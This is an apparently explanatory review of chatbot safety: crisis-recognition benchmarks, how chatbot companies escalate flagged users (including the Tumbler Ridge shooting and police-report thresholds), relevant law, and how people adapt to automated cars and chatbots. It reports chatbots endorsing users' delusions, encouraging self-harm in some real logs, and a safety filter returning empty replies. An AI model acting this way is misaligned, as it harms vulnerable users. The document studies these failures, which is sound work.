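The company Mpathic found a similar weakness when it tested six models in 300 role plays designed by 50 clinicians. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than ambiguous cases, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026).

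### Recognising a crisis and acting on it

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), published in TIME in October, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but often fail to refer users to resources. The findings match those of *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), whose detailed results are less alarming than the TIME headline. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations, each with a checklist of what a good reply should contain. Three AI judges then marked the replies of 25 models by majority vote. The median model satisfied 71 percent of the checklist, weighted by importance, and the best satisfied 88 percent.

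In 35.3 percent of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it missed at least one step that the clinicians had specified for connecting the user to help. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations and found that the model offered some route to another person, often a generic one, in 94.5 percent of them and offered none at any point in the other 5.5 percent. Multiplying 35.3 percent by 5.5 percent suggests that models offered no such route in roughly 2 percent of the conversations where they fully recognised the crisis.

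Longer replies also scored higher, partly because they have room to satisfy more items on a checklist. A simple adjustment for length moved the top model from first to seventh, though it may be too harsh, since naming a crisis line makes a reply longer. The most worrying result was that a safety filter made one model return nothing in 34 percent of conversations where the user grew more agitated, but in under 1 percent of those about planning suicide. A test that counted refusals as safe would have given the model credit for these empty replies.

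People in crisis often turn down the help they are offered, and few tests had covered this. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection for suicide*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots. The user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then refused each recommendation to seek outside help, up to ten times. Every chatbot recommended help at first, and in 99.7 percent of conversations it did so in its first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how they responded to refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 nearly always stopped recommending help after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always continued through all ten. In all five product lines with two versions to compare, the newer version stopped sooner.

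How persistently a model recommends outside help is an imperfect measure of good care. The Claude models rarely repeated the recommendation, but they asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply while the user was refusing help. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the recommendation but seldom asked about safety once the user had changed the subject. Suicide-prevention courses for the public teach people to ask what is stopping someone from seeking help, but only 2 percent of the replies urging outside help did so. Nobody has yet tested which approach makes real users more likely to get help.

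Chatbots look worse in records of real conversations than in the simulations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that when users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 percent of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 percent. The study covers people whose delusions grew over long use, so these rates do not describe ordinary users. But the logs contain failures that newer models almost never produced in Transluce's simulations.

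### Finding problems nobody had defined

All these tests look for failures that somebody thought of beforehand. OpenAI also searches ordinary conversations for problems that nobody has listed, using a method described by Sheahan (2026) in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*. The method relies on the idea that people react when a chatbot fails them, even if they do not realise what went wrong.

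1. Reasoning models search past conversations, from users whose settings allow it, for ones in which the user's mood worsened.
2. For each one, a model judges whether ChatGPT did something that might have caused the change, and quotes the evidence.
3. Models group the diagnoses to reveal common themes.

One user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became apparent only when the user complained that everything was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common request in romance scams. The search found this conversation because the message happened to be full of distress.

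Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. They are therefore worth checking, but mood alone is a weak detector. If 1 percent of other conversations broke a rule, only about 2 percent of those with worsening mood would, so detection depends mainly on the model that makes the diagnosis. Sheahan tested several models in that role on conversations labelled by human experts. GPT-5 balanced precision and recall better than two older models. However, problems were more common in the test set than in real traffic, so precision will be lower in real use.

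The method did pass one useful check. The models identified known differences between versions of ChatGPT, such as GPT-5 being less colloquial than GPT-4o, without being told about them.

Using a worsening mood to identify users in crisis is much like using hard braking to find near-crashes, and it misses some cases in a similar way. A user may grow happier as ChatGPT encourages their delusion, and someone who has decided on suicide may sound calm. Reading a random sample of messages would reveal some of these cases, but at OpenAI's rate of 0.05 percent, a reviewer would have to read about 2,000 messages to find one with any sign of suicidal thoughts or intent.

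## When a chatbot company should involve another person

Once software has flagged a conversation, the company has to decide how to respond. Some responses involve only the company and the user, while others bring in somebody else.

| Response | Who finds out | Likely harm if the user posed no danger |
|---|---|---|
| Change the reply | Nobody | An answer that misses the point |
| Switch to a safer model | Nobody | A slower or more guarded answer |
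| Show a crisis line | Nobody, unless the user calls | Slight annoyance |
| Send the conversation to a human reviewer | Company staff | Loss of privacy |
| Alert a parent or trusted contact | Someone the user knows | Embarrassment or conflict |
| Ban the account | Company staff | Loss of a tool and of past work |
| Report the user to the police | Police, and perhaps family and neighbours | Fear, arrest or injury |

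A ban is a severe penalty, but it gets help to nobody, and the company can no longer see what the user is planning.

### How OpenAI handles a flagged conversation

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's process as of April. Suppose a user spends several evenings describing an attack on a school.

1. Automated systems, including classifiers and reasoning models, flag the account.
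2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged messages in context, along with the user's earlier behaviour, and can dismiss the case, ban the user or pass the case on.
3. If the user has broken the rules badly enough, OpenAI disables the account, may ban the person's other accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal.
4. If the case suggests serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk using structured criteria. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.
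5. If the investigators find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI tells the police.

OpenAI does not publish how many cases reach each stage, so outsiders cannot calculate how many of its flags or police reports are false alarms.

When a user appears to be at risk of suicide, ChatGPT suggests local crisis services and encourages them to talk to a professional or someone they trust. In some cases OpenAI also alerts a person close to the user. In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

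In December 2025, Anthropic described safeguards that show users in crisis a banner with helplines and leave them to decide whether to call. It described no step in which its staff contact a relative, and it allows only adult users, so it has no parents of minors to alert. This protects privacy better than contacting a relative would, but it depends on a person in crisis to make the call.

### Alerting a parent or friend

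NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old American woman who hid her suicidal thoughts from her parents, best friend and therapist but discussed them with ChatGPT for months. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line, but nobody knows whether she called. She died by suicide in February 2025. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that someone who intends to die needs to reach a person trained to assess the risk and get them into care.

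In May 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, which lets adults name someone for the company to notify if they may need support. Four months later, Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reported that someone in crisis might struggle to set up the feature. Better menus would help, but users must still choose a contact before anything goes wrong. Someone determined to hide their thoughts from everyone they know may never choose one. OpenAI could increase the chance that users choose a contact by asking every new user to name one, as many employers ask new staff to do.

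For teenagers, the equivalent is an alert to a parent whose account is linked to theirs. If software and human reviewers detect possible acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent by email, text message or push notification, without showing them the conversation. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, October 2026) covers a report which found that these safeguards had not worked as intended.

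An alert to parents can fail at several points. Suppose one suicidal teenager in five has a linked account, the software detects 80 percent of the dangerous conversations, reviewers confirm 80 percent of those, and parents read 90 percent of the alerts in time. Alerts would then reach the parents of only 12 percent of suicidal teenagers in time. Among families with linked accounts, the figure would be 58 percent, so in this example persuading more families to link accounts would help far more than improving the detector.

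### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and half-brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and a staff member at the local secondary school before killing herself. The attack injured 27 others, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

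OpenAI's software had flagged her account eight months earlier, in June 2025, after she described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees discussed the case and some urged managers to contact the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not report her, judging that her case did not meet its threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

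Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company would now refer the same account to the police. OpenAI had loosened its criteria with advice from mental-health and law-enforcement experts. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI can treat the danger as imminent. O'Leary dated the work with those experts to "several months ago", so the change may have begun before the shooting. The letter does not mention re-examining accounts that OpenAI had banned under the old criteria, which would have been a natural next step.

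The shooter had also opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the police released her name. O'Leary promised better detection of banned users who return, a direct point of contact for Canadian police, and periodic checks of the thresholds in OpenAI's automated systems. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

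Seven victims' families sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and 30 people who were at the school filed further complaints in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports the central allegation that OpenAI's investigators found the user to be a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but the department responsible for public relations overruled them. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, denies that public relations played any part or that Chris Lehane, the executive the plaintiffs hold responsible, was involved in the decision.

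The plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI told banned users how to open a new account, so that "there were no safeguards to evade", as Futurism quotes the complaints. O'Leary had told the minister that OpenAI had a system for catching people who return after a ban, but that it had missed this user.

The two sides also disagree about ChatGPT's replies. The plaintiffs say that it engaged with the shooter's violent fantasies and that updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that she complained about the newer versions and then used ChatGPT over 90 percent less.

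These numbers favour OpenAI on what ChatGPT told her, though 1,800 refusals do not rule out some harmful answers. They favour it less on what the company should have noticed, because software can count refusals and recommendations to seek help, and hundreds of them are a warning sign.

### Setting the threshold for a report

A company deciding whether to call the police does not know whether the user will attack. Let p be the probability of an attack if nobody intervenes, c the cost of reporting someone harmless, and b the net harm that a report prevents when the danger is real. Then:

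expected benefit of a report = p × b − (1 − p) × c

The benefit is positive, and the company should report the user, when:

p > c ÷ (c + b)

Suppose an attack would kill two people, and the police would prevent one such attack in five after a report. At the $14.4 million per death that the National Safety Council uses, b, the expected benefit of reporting a real attacker, is $5.76 million. Suppose also that a false report costs $50,000, counting the fear, the loss of privacy and the small chance that someone gets hurt. The threshold is then 50,000 ÷ (50,000 + 5,760,000), or about 0.9 percent, which means the company should be willing to report about 115 harmless people for each one who would have attacked.

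The result depends heavily on the assumed costs. If a false report costs $5,000, the threshold falls to about 0.087 percent, and if it costs $500,000, the threshold rises to 8 percent. The same formula can be used to set a separate threshold for each response, and the threshold for showing a crisis-line banner is close to zero.

Most people would understand "credible and imminent" to mean much more than a 1 percent chance, so on the first set of assumptions OpenAI's old standard was too strict. Requiring the danger to be imminent is also a problem, because a company that bans a user may get no later chance to decide. Waiting makes sense for someone who will keep seeing the person, as a therapist usually does. In June 2025 the attack was eight months away, so this requirement could have ruled out a report even if everyone at OpenAI had believed the threat.

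A lower threshold might not have prevented the attack. OpenAI has asked the court to send the cases to Canada, partly because the police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are there, according to MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026). The size of b depends on what those people knew and what they would have done with a report from OpenAI.

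### Objections to reporting more users

The formula depends on a probability that nobody knows well. Suppose a company bans 10,000 users a year for violent content and five of them go on to attack someone. The average probability is 0.05 percent, but with only five cases the 95 percent range runs from about 0.016 to 0.12 percent. The whole range is far below the 0.9 percent threshold, so reporting every banned user would do more harm than good. Reviewers would have to pick out people at least 17 times as dangerous as the average banned user, and there is little evidence about whether they can.

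A chatbot company cannot easily learn from experience when to involve another person. If the police visit a user it reported and no attack follows, the company cannot tell whether the report prevented an attack or the user was harmless. It learns about the cases it missed mainly from the news.

Reports can also lead police to injure innocent people, because officers who expect an armed attacker may shoot too soon. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, killed an unarmed man at his front door after a hoax caller described a murder there. If one false report in 1,000 ended in a death, that alone would add $14,400 to the cost of each false report. Someone could also type threats into another person's account to get police sent to that person's home.

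Finally, users who fear a report may stop confiding in the chatbot. More than a million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT, and some, like the woman in NPR's account, tell nobody else. If they stop, the company loses the chance to direct them to help. This harm is hard to include in c because it falls on people whom the company never reports. It is a stronger argument against reporting suicidal users than against reporting those who threaten others, and it supports OpenAI's decision to treat the two groups differently. A clear public rule about what leads to a police report would reduce the fear, but a careful attacker would also learn from it what not to tell the chatbot.

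### What the law requires

Laws on chatbots and crises mostly require companies to refer users to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, meaning those capable of meeting a user's social needs. Operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing suicide and self-harm content, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many referrals they made. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Since November 2025, New York has required AI companions to detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. Neither law, as enacted, requires a company to call the police about a user who threatens others.

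Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online hosting services to inform the authorities when they have information that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety. The Act was written for services that store what users post, so it is debatable whether this duty covers private conversations with a chatbot.

Bill C-34, which Canada's government introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (Ridder, 2026). The Logic reported that a government panel had earlier considered whether to make companies report imminent threats, and that some experts feared a low threshold would damage privacy. An article in the Epoch Times warns that unclear duties, with penalties of up to 3 percent of global revenue, will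 make companies overcautious. The formula supports this concern because if the law punishes a missed report but not a false one, a company saves money by reporting people whose risk is well below the threshold that would be best for everyone. Lawmakers could limit this effect by defining what companies must report and requiring independent audits of false reports.

Without a specific reporting law, the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on general legal duties, and the closest precedent concerns therapists. In 1969 a patient told a psychologist at the University of California that he planned to kill a woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who questioned the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, and he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a patient's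 intended victim. State law now applies the duty when a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. A therapist can meet it by making reasonable efforts to warn both the victim and the police.

OpenAI argues that it has no such "special duty". A therapist has professional training and knows each patient, while a chatbot company has a billion users and knows most of them only through software. But the company's position is closer to a therapist's once trained staff have read a particular user's conversations and debated whether to call the police. Even then, the families might not win on this point alone, because a therapist's duty depends on an identifiable victim. They allege a threat against "real people", and the conversations may show whether the shooter named any. They also accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding the shooter, which raises the separate question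 of what ChatGPT contributed.

British Columbia sued OpenAI in September (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The province wants to recover its own costs, including the cost of a new school. In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, the lawyer Lee notes that no Canadian court has decided whether a technology company owes a duty to warn. Lee argues that the province could pass a reporting law in a single session instead of waiting years for a judgment. Such a law would give companies a clear rule for future cases but would not help the existing victims.

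On 3 December a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, refused to keep the shooter's conversations entirely sealed and allowed only narrow redactions, such as instructions for making weapons. Four days later the court released a less redacted version of the request to dismiss the cases that OpenAI had filed weeks earlier, according to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone. OpenAI has made a similar argument in Florida, where a woman is suing it over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It says there that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That defence is harder to make in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because OpenAI's staff had read some of the shooter's messages and discussed calling the police.

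## How people change their behaviour around the system

If users learn that a chatbot company reports threats to the police, some will stop typing threats, and a detector trained on older messages will miss those users. Any system designed using records of human behaviour from before its release has the same problem, because those records show how people treated human drivers or older software. Once people get to know the new system, rare behaviour can become common, and people can start doing things that nobody had a reason to do before.

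### Exploiting a cautious car

Pedestrians usually wait for cars, partly because the driver might be drunk or looking elsewhere. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) treats the encounter as a game of chicken, in which each side wants to go first but both lose badly if neither gives way. In this game, the pedestrian yields to a human driver but crosses in front of an automated car, which stops because it is never drunk and always obeys the law. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) adds the condition that the car must have enough room to brake.

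An economics blog post, *Autonomous cars, pedestrians, and the game of chicken* (2019), gives payoffs for a game of this kind. The first number in each cell is the pedestrian's payoff and the second is the car's.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Pedestrian goes | 3, 1 | −5, −3 |

Let s be the probability that the car yields. Going is worth 3s − 5(1 − s) to the pedestrian and waiting is worth 1 − s, so going is better when s is above two-thirds. But a payoff of −5 makes being run over less than twice as bad as going first is good. If that payoff is −5,000 instead, going is better only when s is above 99.94 percent. A pedestrian is then better off waiting if one car in 1,000 fails to yield, and going if only one in 10,000 fails to yield. In that game the safer car could hit more people, because everyone would go in front of it and one in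 10,000 would be hit, while everyone would wait for the other car and nobody would be hit.

Real automated cars do not always yield. A Washington Post journalist recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop for him at a crosswalk in one week (Ionescu, 2024, *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*). Waymo said that its car might decide not to stop if cars beside it don't yield (Slashdot, *should waymo robotaxis always stop for pedestrians in crosswalks*). A pedestrian who has seen a Waymo drive past has good reason to wait when the next one approaches.

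Field studies so far give little sign that pedestrians have become reckless around driverless vehicles. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) summarises three experiments with cars that only appeared to be driverless. In one, pedestrians felt less comfortable crossing than in front of an ordinary car, and in the other two they crossed in much the same way. For *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions* (2023), Hulse watched 330 people around real driverless pods in a shared space in London. Some started to cross boldly but then became more hesitant, and people often gave way to a passing pod. Hulse compared these results with published figures for ordinary vehicles, not with ordinary vehicles at the same site, and expected the reassuring result to hold "at least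 in the short term".

People may grow bolder as they learn what a car will do. *Wait or cross?* (2026) summarises a study of 319 jaywalkers in Nanjing, in which people were more likely to rush across when a car slowed, stopped or swerved, and those who had already rushed tended to do so again. But crossing in front of a slowing car is often sensible, so this is weak evidence that people were exploiting the cars' behaviour.

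*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) uses Waymo's recordings to compare 706 cut-ins in front of a Waymo with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven vehicles. The median gap was 7.6 metres in front of a Waymo and 9.6 metres in front of a human driver, and a similar difference remained among vehicles travelling at similar speeds. But the most dangerous gaps, those under 5 metres, were rarer in front of a Waymo (9.1 percent of cut-ins, against 14.4 percent). The median driver who cut in front of a Waymo was also going about 7 km/h faster than it, so the gap would have been widening. A planner tuned to how people cut in on one another would predict the wrong gaps for a Waymo, but the study does not show that people take bigger risks around Waymos.

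Some people deliberately stop robotaxis. In 2023 activists in San Francisco found that they could immobilise one by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. The next year two men there stood in front of a Waymo and demanded the phone number of the woman inside. A human driver could have removed the cone or tried to drive away from the men. Other people have attacked the cars. A crowd in San Francisco's Chinatown burned an empty Waymo in February 2024, and people burned several more during protests in Los Angeles in June 2025. Nobody could have estimated from records of human driving how often people would put cones on robotaxis. News reports are not enough to calculate a rate either, because they do not record how much the robotaxis drove overall.

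### Trusting the system too much

Drivers can also come to rely too much on a system that still needs supervision. Many cars now steer and brake by themselves but need the driver to keep watching the road. In a study published in 2020, researchers at IIHS and MIT lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month. Volunteers whose Volvo could keep itself in its lane were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with the feature as at the start. A test lasting only a few days would have missed this change.

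In March 2018, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot system steered into a highway barrier in Mountain View, California, killing its driver. The NTSB concluded that a game on his phone had probably distracted him. The car had detected no hands on the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also criticised Tesla for checking drivers' attention by measuring force on the steering wheel, because a driver can hold the wheel while looking elsewhere. In August 2025, a Miami jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a death in a 2019 crash, which happened while a driver using Autopilot was reaching for his dropped phone.

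Drivers adapt to the monitoring too. In a study IIHS reported in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla for a month. They received 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, or roughly one every three miles. They usually responded within seconds, but as they learned how the warnings worked, they took their hands off the wheel again sooner after each one, and the warnings did not keep their attention on the road.

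Drivers find it harder to get around monitoring by touching the wheel when a camera tracks their eyes. European Union rules, which have applied to all new cars since July 2026, require a warning when a driver travelling at 50 km/h or more looks away for about 3.5 seconds. At 110 km/h a car covers 107 metres in that time, so the warning may come too late for a sudden hazard. A camera also cannot detect whether a driver facing the road is thinking about it. Companies can also loosen the monitoring. In December 2025 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said its latest software would let drivers text in some traffic conditions. If the software improves, it will fail less often, so drivers will have fewer reminders that it can fail.

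### Beliefs that grow in a long conversation

A chatbot's replies depend on everything earlier in the conversation, including its own messages. If it agrees with a false belief, the user may become more convinced and write something that draws further agreement.

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 390,447 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. A language model labelled 15.3 percent of the users' messages and 28.6 percent of the chatbots' messages as endorsing a delusion. Many users believed that the chatbot was sentient, or that they had made it sentient.

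In the statistical model that Mehta and colleagues fitted, each delusional message makes later ones more likely. The effect fades with every turn, and new messages add to whatever remains:

influence after t turns = initial strength × 0.5^(t ÷ half-life)

An influence of 1 multiplies the odds that a message endorses a delusion by about 2.7.

| Influence | Initial strength | Half-life in turns | Average over the conversations |
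|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User on own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

A user's delusional message has a very strong effect on the chatbot's next reply, but after five turns only 0.003 of it is left. By then, the chatbot's own message still has an influence of 0.32 on its later replies. On average, the chatbot's earlier messages nearly tripled the odds that its next one would endorse a delusion. Per message, users influenced their own later messages almost as strongly as chatbots influenced theirs. The chatbots' higher average probably comes mostly from endorsing delusions more often, which made the effects add up.

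When Mehta and colleagues removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the data much worse. So what the chatbot wrote helps to predict what the user wrote next, even after allowing for the user's own earlier messages. This doesn't show that the chatbot caused the change, because a growing conviction the user had not yet expressed could produce the same pattern. The labelling model also received the three previous messages along with each one, which may have made neighbouring labels more alike. Since all 19 people had experienced delusions, the study cannot show how often chatbots lead to them. An experiment could settle whether the chatbot caused the change, but trying to induce delusions in people would be unethical.

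In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed a broader group of users but measured mood instead of beliefs. For a week, 102 adults chatted for about ten minutes a day with a role-play companion, a chatbot that plays a fictional character. They then stopped for a week. Mood tended to rise during each day's chat. Depression scores fell over the first week in two of the three groups that had started with more loneliness, anxiety or depression. In one of those two groups, the scores rose again after the chats ended, which Deng and colleagues call an emotional rebound.

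The evidence for a rebound is poor. The group had only ten people, and the paper gives a p-value of 0.040 for the rise, but the test statistic printed beside it, 1.05, corresponds to about 0.29, which is far too high to rule out chance. The earlier fall is also doubtful. Deng and colleagues formed the groups partly from people's depression scores on the first day, and people chosen for high scores tend to score lower the next time whatever they do in between. A comparison group that did not use the companion would have shown how much of the fall to expect without it.

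### What designers can do

The most reliable step is to keep measuring after release. In aviation, monitoring showed that pilots were disobeying collision warnings, and engineers used the findings to redesign the system. Robotaxi companies could likewise count how often pedestrians step out in front of their cars and how often they wait, and publish both numbers. For chatbots, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Long-term Measurements* that researchers should follow users for months, because a single session may not show a gradual change. They point to controlled trials of three to twelve weeks, which can separate the chatbot's effect from other causes. However, people in a trial chat on a schedule and know they are being recorded, so they may behave differently from ordinary users.

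Comparing new users with experienced ones can reveal a change that an overall average hides. In Deng and colleagues' study, the share of exchanges that software flagged for harassment fell from 8.0 percent on the first day to 3.8 percent on the seventh. A one-day test of the companion would have overestimated the later rate by a factor of two. The comparison is misleading if certain kinds of people leave early, because the experienced users then differ from the new ones in more than experience. The Volvo study avoided this problem by following the same drivers throughout.

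Designers can also refit the human model to encounters with the system. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (Al-Haideri and Farooq, 2026) fitted a model to pedestrians crossing mid-block near automated vehicles, but the model predicted their movements only moderately well. Refitting has worked better in simulation, where Binny and Dixit brought the failure rate of their safety margins back within its target by repeatedly retraining their predictor on new data. But their simulated vehicles did not learn to exploit a weakness over months, as people might.

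The least proven idea is to vary the system's responses so that people cannot count on it to give way. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) tested this with a real vehicle and 27 pedestrians, who each crossed its path 20 times. When a collision was possible, the vehicle chose at random between full and half speed every half-second. The chance of it slowing rose as the two came closer, but never reached 100 percent. Pedestrians went first in 57 percent of the conflicts.

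Soni and Fox did not test a vehicle that always yields, so their experiment cannot show whether unpredictability reduces exploitation. The vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second, and the pedestrians behaved as if a collision were no worse than losing three seconds. The researchers had to make three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been testing the human safety operator and would have been less aggressive without one. A robotaxi with reliable emergency braking would have the same problem, because people who know it will stop at the last moment have no reason to believe it might hit them.

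Unpredictability can also be dangerous. *How do active road users act around autonomous vehicles?* (Alozi and Hussein, 2024) studied 1,492 hours of automated driving and found that inconsistent behaviour by the vehicles led pedestrians and cyclists to make risky evasive moves. Making the car assertive in ways that people can anticipate is more promising. WSJ's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars will now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. This makes the cars harder to block, but it does not show that fewer people try.

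Mehta and colleagues' results suggest breaking the influence of a chatbot's own earlier messages. The researchers recommend testing both whether a chatbot avoids endorsing a delusion and whether it can recover after endorsing one. Anthropic's tests that start midway through real conversations measure something close to recovery, but they score only the chatbot's replies. Nobody has yet shown that a better reply at that point changes what the user believes.
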